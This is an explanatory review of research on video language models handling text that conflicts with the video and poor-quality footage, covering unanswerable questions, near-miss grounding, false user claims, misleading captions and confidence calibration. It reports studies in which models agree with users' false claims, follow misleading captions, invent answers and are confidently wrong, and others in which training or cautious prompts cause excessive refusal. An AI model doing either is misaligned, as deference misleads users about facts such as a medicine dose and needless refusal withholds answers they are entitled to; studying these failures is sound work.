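
Dong and colleagues compared halving each frame's width and height with three "pruning" methods, which encode each frame at full resolution and then discard most of its tokens. All four methods left the model with a quarter of the usual tokens for the same 16 frames. Average accuracy fell from 51.8% to 49.9% with smaller frames and to between 47.9% and 48.4% with pruning. The model thus did better with a coarse view of the whole frame than with a sharp view of selected parts, at least on tests where few questions depend on small print.

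## What does a model do when the text does not match the video?

Video LLMs rarely flag a question or claim that does not fit the video, even when the picture is sharp. They may name the breed of a cat that isn't there, give a time for an event that never happens, or confirm a false statement. The right response depends on the kind of mismatch. In the examples below, the video shows a person holding a syrup bottle whose label gives a dose of 2.5 ml, then putting the bottle in a cupboard.

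| Mismatch | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Text from another video | "Find the moment when the man repairs the bicycle." | There is no such moment. |
| Text wrong in one detail | "Find the moment when the person puts the bottle in the fridge." | There is no such moment, because the bottle goes in a cupboard. |
| Question the video cannot answer | "How much did the syrup cost?" | The video does not show the price. |
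| Claim the video contradicts | The user says that the dose is 25 ml, or a caption on the screen does. | The label gives 2.5 ml. |

### Questions that the video cannot answer

Developers train video LLMs mostly on questions written from the content of the video, so nearly every training question has an answer. As a result, a model may answer a question about something even when it can detect that the thing is missing from the video. In an example from *Can Video LLMs Refuse to Answer?* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a model correctly replied that a video contained no cat, but named a breed when asked "What is the breed of the cat in the video?"

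To measure the problem and train models to avoid it, Yoon and colleagues built a dataset called UVQA:

1. They start with a video and a correct description of it.
2. A program changes one object, relation or attribute in the description. It picks the replacement from the same category, so a colour replaces a colour and the new description still sounds natural.
3. GPT-4 Turbo writes a question based on the altered description, along with a reference reply that declines to answer and explains why.

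UVQA has 30,000 training questions and 300 test questions that people checked, all of which cannot be answered from the video. For example, if the description "a person holds a bottle" was changed to "a person holds a cup", the question might be "What colour is the cup?" Yoon and colleagues added equal numbers of answerable questions from other datasets, because a model could otherwise score perfectly by refusing to answer anything.

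All of these UVQA questions contain a false premise, so a good score shows that a model can spot a wrong detail. It doesn't show that the model would decline to guess when asked "How much did the syrup cost?" about a video that shows the syrup but doesn't give the price.

Two of the metrics compare each model before and after training:

discretion = share of the unanswerable questions it failed to refuse before training that it refuses afterwards,

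excessive refusal = share of the answerable questions it got right before training that it refuses afterwards.

A third metric, permissiveness, is the share of questions the model wrongly refused before training that it attempts afterward. Discretion counts a refusal even if the model gives the wrong reason, whereas overall accuracy requires the right one.

Yoon and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate reference replies, with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches it to favour a better reply over a worse one.

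| Model | Training | Discretion | Excessive refusal | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | Supervised | 66% | 50% | 24% → 47% |
| Video-LLaVA | DPO | 59% | 14% | 24% → 49% |
| VideoChat2 | Supervised | 85% | 25% | 22% → 51% |
| VideoChat2 | DPO | 71% | 9% | 22% → 54% |
| VLM-RLAIF | Supervised | 67% | 10% | 25% → 52% |
| VLM-RLAIF | DPO | 64% | 8% | 25% → 53% |

Before training, all three models scored 0.00 on recognising unanswerable questions, so all their correct answers came from the answerable half. Video-LLaVA answered about 144 of 300 questions correctly. After supervised training, it refused about 72 of those 144, while after DPO it refused only about 20. Overall accuracy is almost the same for the two methods, so it does not show this difference.

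Yoon and colleagues also tried a method that needs no training. GPT-4 Turbo split each question into simple checks such as "Is there a cat?", and the video LLM answered these first. This worked better than asking the original question directly but worse than training, and it made evaluation six times as expensive.

The three trained models are now old. In a separate comparison, increasing model size from 7 to 72 billion parameters improved answers to ordinary questions but did not significantly change how well models handled unanswerable ones.

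### Searching for a moment that does not exist

Temporal grounding is the task of finding the moment in a video that a text describes. The model returns a start and an end time. It is scored by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and correct segments divided by the total time the two cover together. Many models return a segment for any text, even text that describes a different video.

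Earlier work trained models to refuse mismatched text by pairing videos with text from other videos. In *Learning to Refuse*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that this teaches only coarse differences. A model can reject "the person is riding a bicycle" for a kitchen scene because nothing matches, yet still return a segment for "the chef is cutting steaks" when the chef is cooking pasta.

They therefore built a training set with 2,500 matching texts and 7,500 near misses. GPT-5-mini changed one, two or three details in each original text, such as an action, an object, a colour or the order of events, and wrote an explanation of the mismatch.

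Lee and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each text, and training makes replies that score above the group's average more likely. The central part of the score is

- the IoU, if the text matches and the model returns a segment,
- 1, if the text does not match and the model returns no segment,
- 0 otherwise.

The model also receives rewards for following the reply format, explaining the mismatch and reconstructing the original text from the video and the altered text. The reconstruction reward encourages it to find the exact detail that is wrong.

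The table shows F1 scores, which combine missed refusals and false ones, for two of the models before and after training.

| Model | One detail wrong | Two details wrong | Three details wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-R1 | 60.0 → 70.6 | 77.5 → 86.8 | 86.3 → 93.1 |
| VideoChat-R1 | 53.0 → 65.9 | 67.9 → 82.9 | 78.8 → 89.7 |

Models find it harder to refuse correctly when fewer details in the text are wrong. Shuffled texts are easier for them than near misses as a group. Before training, VideoChat-R1 scored 86.5 on ActivityNet videos with shuffled texts but 64.4 with near misses. A model that never refuses would score 33.3 in both tests. Time-R1's published score of 95.0 on shuffled ActivityNet texts after training is probably a copying error, because every figure in that row of the table also appears in its results for another dataset.

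After training on shuffled texts, Time-R1's score on texts with one wrong detail fell from 60.0 to 55.6. The gains in the table therefore seem to depend on training with texts that have one wrong detail, not just on training the model to refuse.

GPT-5-mini wrote the near misses for both training and testing, so a model might have learned to recognise its style. To check this, Lee and colleagues had people write 100 near misses and tested the models on these and 100 matching texts. Time-R1 still improved, from 57.1 to 71.2. Its explanations improved less, as the overlap between the types of mismatch it named and those in the human explanations rose only from 12.0% to 19.8%. It therefore often refused without identifying the right detail.

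The training cost little accuracy on ordinary searches. Average IoU went from 41.2% to 41.3% for Time-R1 and from 36.4% to 35.5% for VideoChat-R1.

### Lost in encoding or overridden later?

*Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues, 2026) describes two separate ways a model may miss a mismatch between text and video. The model may fail to encode the relevant visual detail, so the detail never reaches the language model. Or it may encode the detail, but a prior overrides it, such as a user's statement or the usual order of events.

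Researchers trained linear probes on the internal features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to predict camera movement and whether a video played forwards or backwards. For camera movement, which had four possible answers, a probe on the vision encoder was right 39.3% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance. Probes on later stages did no better. For playback direction, a probe on the vision encoder was right 73.1% of the time. Accuracy was still 67.9% at layer 9 of the language model but fell to 51.4%, close to chance, by layer 18.

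A change to the language model might preserve the direction of play, but it cannot restore a movement that the encoder failed to represent. A linear probe can miss information held in a more complex form, so low accuracy doesn't prove that the information is absent. The probes on the encoder and the language model also used different kinds of input, so the decline in accuracy within the language model is better evidence than the drop from the encoder to the language model.

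### Does the model agree with a false claim?

Sethuraman and colleagues' test set, REVEAL, includes 2,232 questions about false claims. In each, the user poses as a video expert, makes a plausible but false statement about a video from a wearable camera and asks whether it is true. The statement might swap two events, replace "slicing" with "mincing" or call a glass bowl wooden.

People rejected 89.6% of the false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 78.9%, and the other ten models each rejected fewer than half. GPT-5-nano rejected 48.1%, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL rejected 41.0%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B rejected 29.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also generated the false claims, which may have given it an advantage, though Sethuraman and colleagues repeated the generation with another model as a check.

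Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow users' requests, may contribute to the problem. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 37.8% of the claims before instruction tuning and 29.1% after it. The tuned version's attention to the video also dropped much more when the prompt contained a false claim. This is only a correlation, because Sethuraman and colleagues did not test whether restoring the attention improved the answers.

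All the claims in this test were false, so a model that says "yes" to everything scores zero. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that the results cannot show whether models defer to the user's false belief or tend to agree with any claim. Telling these apart requires testing true claims as well.

Cao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Caved or Convinced*, tested both. They inserted two short action clips into a longer background video and had the user state which action came first. They then swapped the clips, so the same statement was true of one video and false of the other. The table gives results for six of the nine models tested when the 16 sampled frames showed both actions. The first column is calculated from the models' scores when the user made no claim.

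| Model | Correct order without a claim | Accepts a true claim | Accepts a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | 76% | 77% | 26% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 73% | 95% | 82% |
| Molmo2-8B | 83% | 99% | 87% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 76% | 98% | 93% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 78% | 99% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52% | 95% | 93% |

Most models accepted almost any claim. Molmo2-8B usually identified the order correctly without a claim but accepted 87% of false claims, a clear case of text overriding visual evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could hardly identify the order, so it had little visual evidence for the text to override. InternVL3-8B was the exception, showing that a model of this size can use the frames to evaluate a claim.

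These figures also show why making a model rely less on users' claims is a poor general remedy. If the model cannot distinguish true claims from false ones, it will reject more of both.

Cao and colleagues instead leave the claim out when they determine the order. They run the model on the sampled frames forwards and backwards. If u is the probability it gives to "A came first" with the frames in order and ū the probability with the frames reversed, they average the difference over several sets of frames:

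R = average of (u − ū).

Reversing the frames should flip an answer based on them, giving an R far from zero, while an answer based on a prior stays the same and gives an R close to zero. If R lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the system samples more frames or abstains. The five models that could read the order answered only 47% to 85% of the cases, and 92% to 100% of those answers were right. The method works for questions about order because reversing the frames reverses the correct answer, but it cannot check something like the dose on a label, which is the same in either direction.

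### Misleading text on the screen

A false claim can also appear in the video frames themselves, since short videos on social media often have on-screen captions describing the scene. In *VisualTrust*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models rely on such captions over what the camera recorded.

Zhu and colleagues made 5,063 cases from 2,811 videos. Each case includes the same video without a caption, with an accurate caption, and with a misleading caption that differs from the accurate one in a single fact. The question asks about that fact, and one of the wrong options matches the misleading caption. They reworded or removed questions that the caption could legitimately answer. For example, "What is the price?" might refer to a caption, but "the price on the shelf tag" does not.

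Across eleven recent models, average accuracy was 90.1% without a caption, 98.5% with an accurate one and 51.9% with a misleading one. Of the answers that were correct without a caption, 42.8% switched to the false option the misleading caption supported, and only 0.6% to another wrong option. The misleading captions therefore did more than distract the models or cover something important.

More capable models were not reliably more resistant. Qwen3.5 switched in 47.5% of cases at 9 billion parameters and in 45.6% at 397 billion. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Seed 2.1 Pro were about equally accurate without captions, but Gemini switched in 26.5% of cases and Seed in 46.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the lowest rate, at 23.4%.

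Models switched in 72.1% of cases when the fact was whether an event happened or succeeded, but in only 21.7% when it was a number on display and 7.7% when it was the subject of the whole video. A false caption about the syrup dose would therefore probably mislead models less often than one saying that the person drank the syrup.

Zhu and colleagues also examined 600 written reasoning traces from three models. Depending on the model, 75% to 100% of the traces that led to a switched answer cited the caption as evidence. When such traces mentioned the contradiction with the scene, they explained it away 86% of the time. The traces give the models' stated reasons, which may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

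Following captions isn't always a mistake, because accurate ones help. If p is the share of accurate captions, average accuracy with captions is

98.5p + 51.9(1 − p),

which equals the 90.1% without captions when p is about 0.82. On these questions, then, the average model benefits from captions if more than about four in five are accurate. A system that simply removed all captions would lose this benefit.

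The remedy that Zhu and colleagues propose, DEAR, removes a caption only when it seems to conflict with other evidence. It uses the same model for up to three separate steps:

1. The model looks for conflicting accounts of the relevant fact. It sees the video and the question, but not the answer options.
2. If it finds a conflict, a second run judges which account is relevant and credible, then masks or cuts the other from the video.
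3. A new run, called the reader, answers the question from the edited video. It does not see the conflict report or the reasons for the edit.

| Accuracy with a misleading caption | Direct answer | Model reviews its own answer | DEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 49.4% | 54.6% | 85.2% |
| Seed 2.1 Pro | 47.2% | 50.4% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 64.0% | 70.0% | 81.8% |

DEAR did not lower accuracy with accurate captions or with no captions. Hiding the claim from the reader was essential, because accuracy for Qwen3.5-Plus dropped to 52.4% when the claim stayed visible, only 3 points above its accuracy when answering directly. This fits the reasoning traces, which often mentioned the conflict but still followed the caption.

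The test suits this remedy because the scene always contains enough evidence for the correct answer. If the syrup label were blurred and an accurate caption gave the dose, hiding the caption would remove the only readable source of the dose. *VisualTrust* does not test DEAR on degraded video.

### What no-video controls show

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly with the video and 45 in a control without it. The video raises the score by only 25 points, so the 70% alone is a poor measure of how well the model interprets the video. The control shows which questions the model can guess without the video, but not whether it also guessed them when the video was available.

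REVEAL goes further with recipe videos, in which the usual order of steps makes the answer easy to predict. If the options list "cut", "cook" and "serve", a model can guess that serving comes last without watching. Sethuraman and colleagues kept the text the same and replaced the video in three ways:

- With black frames, the model should say that it cannot tell.
- With an unrelated video, it should say that the action is absent.
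- With the steps in a different order, it should follow the video. If the video shows cutting, serving and then cooking, the last step is cooking.

| Correct responses | Black frames | Unrelated video | Reordered steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 96.1% | 94.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.3% | 72.4% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5-nano | 56.8% | 27.8% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 14.9% | 19.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 15.6% | 23.0% | 20.4% |

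The reordered videos give the most direct evidence of a language prior, because a model relying on that prior would give a specific wrong answer even though the video shows the correct one. Across all three conditions, 56% to 70% of each model's errors were the answer that the usual order suggests, compared with 2.6% of people's errors.

Gemini 2.5 Pro handled unrelated and reordered videos fairly well but almost always invented an answer when the video was black. Its accuracy fell from 9.3% with 10 seconds of black frames to 1.0% with 45 seconds. A model may treat a black video as an unusual input rather than as missing evidence, so testing with black videos alone cannot show how it handles a real video that lacks the answer.

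Leading text can also reduce the effect of a video the model is given. Sethuraman and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B's next-token probabilities for a real video and for random noise. With a neutral prompt, the difference (measured as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions) was 1.98. With a leading prompt, it was only 0.10, so the model's output was nearly the same for a real video as for noise. They made this comparison in only one model.

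### Does poor video make a model rely more on text?

It seems likely that a model would lean more on the text as the picture gets worse. Testing this requires four conditions: clear and poor video, each with and without a misleading claim. Let E be the share of answers that match the false claim. The claim's effect grows with poor quality if

(E_poor, claim − E_poor, no claim) − (E_clear, claim − E_clear, no claim) > 0.

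Comparing only the two conditions with a claim would not be enough, because poor video causes some of the same errors without any claim.

In *INFACT*, Yang, Min and colleagues (2026) used the same 9,800 questions to test models separately on poor video and on misleading evidence. In one part, they added noise, motion blur or heavy compression to the video. In the other, they added false or irrelevant subtitles, garbled subtitles that were out of step with the video, or noise designed to mislead a vision encoder. For each change, they measured the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

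Across 14 models, misleading evidence generally harmed performance more than loss of quality did. This comparison depends on the strengths chosen for each, and the "misleading" group includes the designed noise, which isn't text. No video had both blur and false subtitles, so the results cannot show whether either makes the other's effect worse.

Cao and colleagues tested how models respond to a user's claim when the sampled frames don't show the relevant evidence. They shifted the sampling times so that the 16 frames missed both actions, but kept the number of frames and the claim the same. InternVL3-8B then accepted 59% of false claims, up from 26%.

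Removing the frames that showed the two actions mainly took away the evidence for telling true claims from false ones, and the tendency to agree grew only slightly. Without those frames, the videos with true and false claims looked identical, so the model accepted both kinds of claim at the same rate, 59%. For true claims, this was a drop from 77%. Averaged over both kinds, agreement rose from about 52% to 59%. For the other four models that could read the order of the actions, the average changed by between −0.5 and 3.5 percentage points.

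Blur and compression could act differently, because they leave some of the visual evidence and can degrade the scene more than the text that describes it. Video compression doesn't affect a user's typed message, and a caption in large letters may stay readable after compression that makes a small label unreadable. Running *VisualTrust* at several bitrates would test this.

### Mismatched pairs in the training data

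Mismatched text also occurs in training, where it can teach a model the wrong associations. In large collections of how-to videos, the speaker's narration serves as a free description of the picture. But people often talk about something else, or mention an action before or after they show it. For example, a speaker might say "my daughter had a cold last week" while opening a bottle of cough syrup, and "I've poured out one dose" only after pouring it.

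Ordinary contrastive training treats the sentence spoken during a clip as its correct description, so it would teach the model that opening a bottle looks like "my daughter had a cold". MIL-NCE, a loss function that Miech and colleagues introduced in 2020, relaxes this assumption. (The retrieval model of the same name in Schiappa and colleagues' test used this loss.) It treats several sentences spoken around the same time as possible descriptions and requires only that they fit the clip better as a group than unrelated sentences do. In simplified form, with s(x, y) as the similarity between clip x and sentence y, the loss is

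L = −log [ Σ_P exp s(x, y) / (Σ_P exp s(x, y) + Σ_N exp s(x, y)) ],

where P is the set of nearby sentences and N a set of sentences from other videos.

Suppose three nearby sentences have similarities of 0, 0 and 3 with the clip. When training increases these similarities, it weights each sentence in proportion to the exponential of its similarity. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 20, so the third sentence, which already fits best, gets about 91% of the weight, and the two irrelevant sentences have little influence.

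The method depends on at least one nearby sentence being relevant. If the speaker talks about something else for a whole minute, the loss still pulls the clip towards one of the wrong sentences. Filtering can remove such clips before training, but it also discards usable video when the filter is wrong. Realignment moves a sentence to the moment it describes or replaces the narration with better-matched text. Lee and colleagues took some of their training texts from HT-Step, a dataset of this kind that links steps from written instructions to moments in how-to videos. They did not compare these texts with raw narration, so their results don't show how much the better alignment helped.

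Training on video-text pairs that match better may not be enough to teach a model fine distinctions. In MIL-NCE, the unrelated sentences come from other videos, much like the shuffled texts that failed to prepare Time-R1 for text that is only slightly wrong. A model probably also needs hard negatives, which are sentences that get a small detail wrong, such as "puts the bottle in the fridge" when the video shows someone putting it in a cupboard.

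## Can a model tell that the video is too poor to answer from?

Models often give wrong answers about poor video with nearly the same confidence as right answers about good video. This makes the errors harder to catch, because a system can't use low confidence to flag them. If a model misreads a blurred syrup label as 25 ml with low confidence, the app can ask the user to hold the bottle closer or request a higher bitrate, but if the confidence is high, the app will pass on the wrong dose.

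### Calibration and telling right answers from wrong ones

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and compute

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b of the n answers fall into bin b.

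Suppose a model answers 100 questions about labels and reports 90% confidence every time. With sharp video it gets 90 right, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. With blurred video it gets only 60 right but still reports 90% confidence, so its ECE is 30 percentage points. A system that accepts every answer with at least 80% confidence would accept 10 wrong answers with the sharp video and 40 with the blurred video.

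Even the perfect calibration on sharp video is of little use here, because the confidence is the same for right and wrong answers and no threshold can separate them. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. In the example it is 0.5, no better than chance.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of single images, shows that the confidence score with the better ECE can have a much worse AUROC. One model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.011 and an AUROC of 0.56, while the token probabilities for the same answers had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.95.

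### Stated confidence and token probabilities

A system can ask the model to state its confidence, read the probabilities the model assigns to its answer tokens, or measure picture quality separately. Ortiz (2026) tested the first two in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, using Gemini 2.0 Flash and 300 multiple-choice questions. The model received either up to 18 frames or only 6, so the study tested missing frames rather than blur. Median stated confidence was 0.9 in both cases, and the token probabilities had the same problem. Ortiz concludes that the model's confidence does not track how much evidence it has.

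A threshold on stated confidence gave a more encouraging result. With all the frames, it cut the error rate from 23.6% to 9.4%, and the system still answered 63.7% of the questions. With six frames and the same threshold, the system declined more questions, answering 53.7%, and the error rate on those it answered stayed at about 9%. Median confidence does not show this change because it does not measure how many answers fall below the threshold. Six frames may also have been enough for many of the questions, since a third asked about static details.

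*Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested two small models on still photographs rather than video. It used 100 pictures of food under six degradations, including compression, motion blur and low light. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Its token probabilities separated right from wrong answers much better, with an AUROC of 0.95 or 0.96 under the strongest compression, motion blur and downscaling. However, each of these AUROC values is based on only five to eight wrong answers.

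In severe low light, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, about the same as guessing among four options, but the model's stated confidence dropped by only 0.03 and its average token probability by only 0.06. Neither measure gave a useful warning in this case, so Ferdous recommends a separate check of image quality before the model runs.

A small change in average confidence can still move many answers below a strict threshold. *Bigger or Cheaper?* set a threshold on token probabilities so that each model answered questions on 90% of clean images, then applied the same threshold to degraded images. In severe low light, a 2-billion-parameter model answered only 48% of the questions, and 6% of all questions got a wrong answer that passed the threshold. Under severe glare, it answered 65%, and wrong answers that passed rose to 12% of all questions, compared with 2% on clean images. A 7-billion-parameter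 model declined to answer instead of giving wrong answers that passed the threshold.

Token probabilities are not always this informative. Erol found that on VQAv2, a general set of image questions, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a nearly constant confidence of about 0.999, which varies too little to identify the doubtful answers.

### Driving scenes under glare, fog and blur

*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on driving questions with images affected by glare, fog, motion blur or lens occlusion. Most questions come with a single image or simultaneous views from several cameras, and only some come with consecutive frames.

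The table shows Qwen3.5-9B's results on 1,117 questions that use several camera views and ask about objects, counts and directions. The AUROC is based on an uncertainty score that combines the spread of the output probabilities with the contribution of important image regions.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE (points) | Accuracy + ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.1% | 49.5 | 91.6% | 0.67 |
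| Glare | 29.5% | 63.4 | 92.9% | 0.60 |
| Fog | 40.6% | 52.2 | 92.8% | 0.62 |
| Motion blur | 41.5% | 51.9 | 93.4% | 0.62 |
| Lens occlusion | 40.9% | 51.2 | 92.1% | 0.65 |

Glare lowered accuracy by 12.6 points, but the model's average confidence appears to have risen slightly, from about 92% to 93%. These confidence figures are the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which equals average confidence if the model is overconfident in every confidence bin. Motion blur barely changed accuracy but made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

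ECE can improve while confidence becomes less useful. Under glare, the accuracy of DriveFusionQA-4B, a model trained for driving questions, rose from 35.3% to 36.4% and its ECE fell from 23.8 to 22.0 points, but its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.55.

The results also depend on the questions. On questions from French driving-theory tests, the corruptions changed each model's accuracy by at most 2.2 points. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.57 even with clean images, so the corruptions had little useful signal to remove. An image-enhancement method raised the accuracy of Alpamayo-1.5, another driving model, by 6.7 to 7.8 points on these questions but made its confidence less reliable.

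Mammen and colleagues drew the strength of each corruption from a single range, so their results do not show how confidence changes with severity. They also did not test whether the models would decline to answer.

### Robust-TO: measuring the quality of each frame

He, Choi and Yoon (2026), in *Confidence-Aware Tool Orchestration for Robust Video Understanding*, argue that video LLMs have a "blind trust problem", meaning that the models treat all frames as equally reliable and their confidence stays largely unchanged when the frames get worse. They cite earlier work for the claim about confidence and did not measure it in the models they compared.

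Their system, Robust-TO, adds a separate quality measure and carries it through to the answer:

1. It scores each frame for blur (few sharp changes in brightness), poor exposure (too dark or too bright) and occlusion (few visible edges). It rescales each score across the frames of the video and averages the three into a disturbance score d, from 0 for the best frames to 1 for the worst.
2. It ranks frames by (1 − d) · sim(frame, question), where sim measures how relevant the frame is to the question, and keeps 4 to 12 of them.
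3. It splits the question into simpler ones and sends each to a tool, such as an object detector or a text reader. If blur is the main problem, it prefers a tool that describes the frame as a whole.
4. It multiplies each tool's own confidence by the average of 1 − d over the least reliable third of the frames that the tool received.
5. It bases the answer on high-confidence results. Medium-confidence results count only if they agree, and low-confidence results only if nothing better is available, in which case the answer must mention the uncertainty.

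For example, suppose the text reader reads "2.5 ml" from six frames with a confidence of 0.95. If the two worst frames have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, their average is 0.65 and the final confidence is 0.95 × 0.65 ≈ 0.62. This counts as medium, because high confidence starts at 0.7.

He, Choi and Yoon used reinforcement learning to train the system to answer correctly, gather high-confidence evidence and avoid resource-intensive tools. The reward for confidence does not depend on whether the answer is right, so a confident wrong answer scores higher than an unconfident wrong answer that used the same tools. This gives the system no direct incentive to be well calibrated.

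The test used 1,028 questions about city videos with motion blur, noise, glare, occlusion and low light. Each corruption had medium severity and affected 40% to 60% of the frames.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Average under corruption | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.4% | 32.2% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.3% | 38.1% | 6.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26.9% | 17.5% | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 33.4% | 26.5% | 6.9 |
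| Video-R1 (Qwen3-VL) | 52.0% | 48.5% | 3.5 |
| Robust-TO (Qwen3-VL) | 57.3% | 54.3% | 3.0 |

The other models lost 3.5 to 9.4 points, much less than the 15 to 30 points the paper's abstract mentions. Robust-TO was the most accurate under corruption, 5.8 points ahead of Video-R1, a model trained to reason about video. But it was already 5.3 points ahead on clean video, so nearly all of its lead comes from better answers in general, not from greater robustness.

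Frame selection has a clearer effect on robustness. In the version built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it raised accuracy by 1.6 points on clean video and 3.6 points on corrupted video. It also cut the time per question from 244 to 158 seconds, which is still far too slow for a live assistant. The system makes about six tool calls per question, and training took about 112 hours on four A100 GPUs.

A comparison with two established measures of image quality, NIQE and BRISQUE, also favours Robust-TO's scores. But its figures are unreliable, because the Qwen2.5-VL version is listed at 53.4% to 55.8% under the five corruptions here and at 46.1% to 48.3% in the main results.

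Robust-TO rescales its quality scores within each video, so they rank frames against one another but do not measure absolute quality. A syrup clip that is out of focus from start to finish could get much the same scores as a sharp one. About half the frames in every test video were undamaged, so the test shows that the system can find better frames but does not show whether it can recognise a video with no usable ones.

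He, Choi and Yoon did not test low bitrate, low resolution or multiple severity levels. They call the confidence values "calibrated" but report neither ECE nor AUROC, so it is unknown whether low confidence predicts wrong answers. They also do not report how often the system labels an answer uncertain.

None of the three sources of confidence has yet been shown to reliably flag wrong answers about blurred or compressed video. The video evidence for stated confidence and token probabilities covers only missing frames and a single model. Separate quality measures have improved accuracy on partly corrupted video, but a quality score alone is not enough to tell whether a question is answerable, because that also depends on how fine a detail the question is about.

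### Do models decline more often as the picture gets worse?

How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on its instructions, even when the picture is clear. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) tested three models on the same single images, once with an ordinary instruction and once with an instruction to abstain unless the answer was clearly visible. Qwen3-VL-8B never abstained under the ordinary instruction but abstained on 28% to 56% of questions under the cautious one, depending on the test. When asked where a bus was, it answered "On the street" under the ordinary instruction and "Not visible" under the cautious one. LLaVA-v1.6's abstention rate rose from 0% to between 3% and 13%.

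Gupta and Chakraborty also measured how heavily blurring the images changed the output probabilities. The blur lowered the score of the reply's first word in both answers and refusals, so both depended on the image. They take this as evidence that the models could still detect what they refused to report. But a refusal's first word isn't part of an answer, so its lower score shows that the image influenced the decision to refuse, not necessarily that the model could detect the answer.

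The study also compared the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens and the entropy of the output. Both measures were similar whether the models answered or refused, so token probabilities alone do not explain the refusals. The study compared refusal rates between instructions, not between clear and blurred images, so it cannot show whether blur makes models refuse more often.

Other image studies give mixed evidence on whether models decline to answer when an image is severely degraded. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, the strongest blur lowered accuracy on yes/no questions about objects from 92.7% to 56.8%, not far above guessing, yet the models did not consistently abstain. In one example from *Know What You do Not Know* (2025), Claude identified a bridge in Kyoto with 90% confidence. As defocus increased, its confidence fell to 70% at the third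 of five severity levels and its answers became vaguer or wrong, but it did not refuse to answer. In another example, it refused at the highest level of noise.

Giving a model an explicit option to decline can help. In *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), models with this option rejected ambiguous corrupted images and classified nearly all the others correctly. But rejecting an image that is hard to classify is simpler than deciding whether a blurred video still shows the detail needed to answer a question.

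*Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026) describes a more systematic test for medical images. The test increases blur or noise in 14 steps, the last being a black image, and records the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each step. It also repeats the questions without the option to abstain. None of the video studies covered here includes such a test. A video version would also need to vary how many frames are degraded.

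## Do test results predict performance in deployment?

Tests with artificial corruptions can separate strong models from weak ones, but they don't reliably predict which of two similar models will do better on real footage. The best evidence is on driving in bad weather. The evidence on blur and low bitrate is limited to one comparison of image statistics and one network measurement with a phone in an elevator.

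### Driving clips from real bad weather

Besides its synthetic set, GRAPE-Bench has a natural set of 572 driving clips with 1,716 questions. Of these clips, 190 show rain, 153 night driving, 109 snow, and 100 fog or haze, while the other 20 fall outside these groups. Annotators inspected every clip and finalized one question for each of the three levels, sometimes starting from an AI model's draft. By contrast, nearly all the questions in the synthetic set passed only automatic checks.

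He et al. tested six proprietary and 24 open-weight models on the natural set. The table shows the two best models of each kind and the weakest overall.

| Model | Type | Rain | Snow | Night | Fog | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Proprietary | 86.3% | 86.9% | 86.5% | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Proprietary | 84.2% | 85.6% | 84.7% | 93.7% | 86.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 83.7% | 83.2% | 83.9% | 93.0% | 85.4% |
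| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Open-weight | 81.9% | 81.7% | 82.4% | 89.3% | 83.2% |
| Ovis2.5-2B | Open-weight | 54.0% | 49.2% | 56.2% | 67.3% | 56.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5.5 by only about 24 questions, which could be chance.

A high score on the natural clips does not prove that a model is robust, because there are no clear-weather versions of the clips to measure an accuracy loss against. For example, all 30 models scored highest in fog, but this may be because fog does little harm, the haze in these clips is thin, or the questions about them are easy. In the synthetic set, artificial fog and rain lowered accuracy by almost the same amount (8.7 and 8.9 points).

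The natural set doesn't isolate blur or low bitrate either. A night clip may contain motion blur because the camera needs longer exposures in the dark, and drops on a windscreen may smear part of the picture, but the clips are labelled only by weather or time of day. GRAPE-Bench therefore has no results from natural clips to compare with the losses from defocus, motion blur and compression in the synthetic set.

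### Do models keep their ranking?

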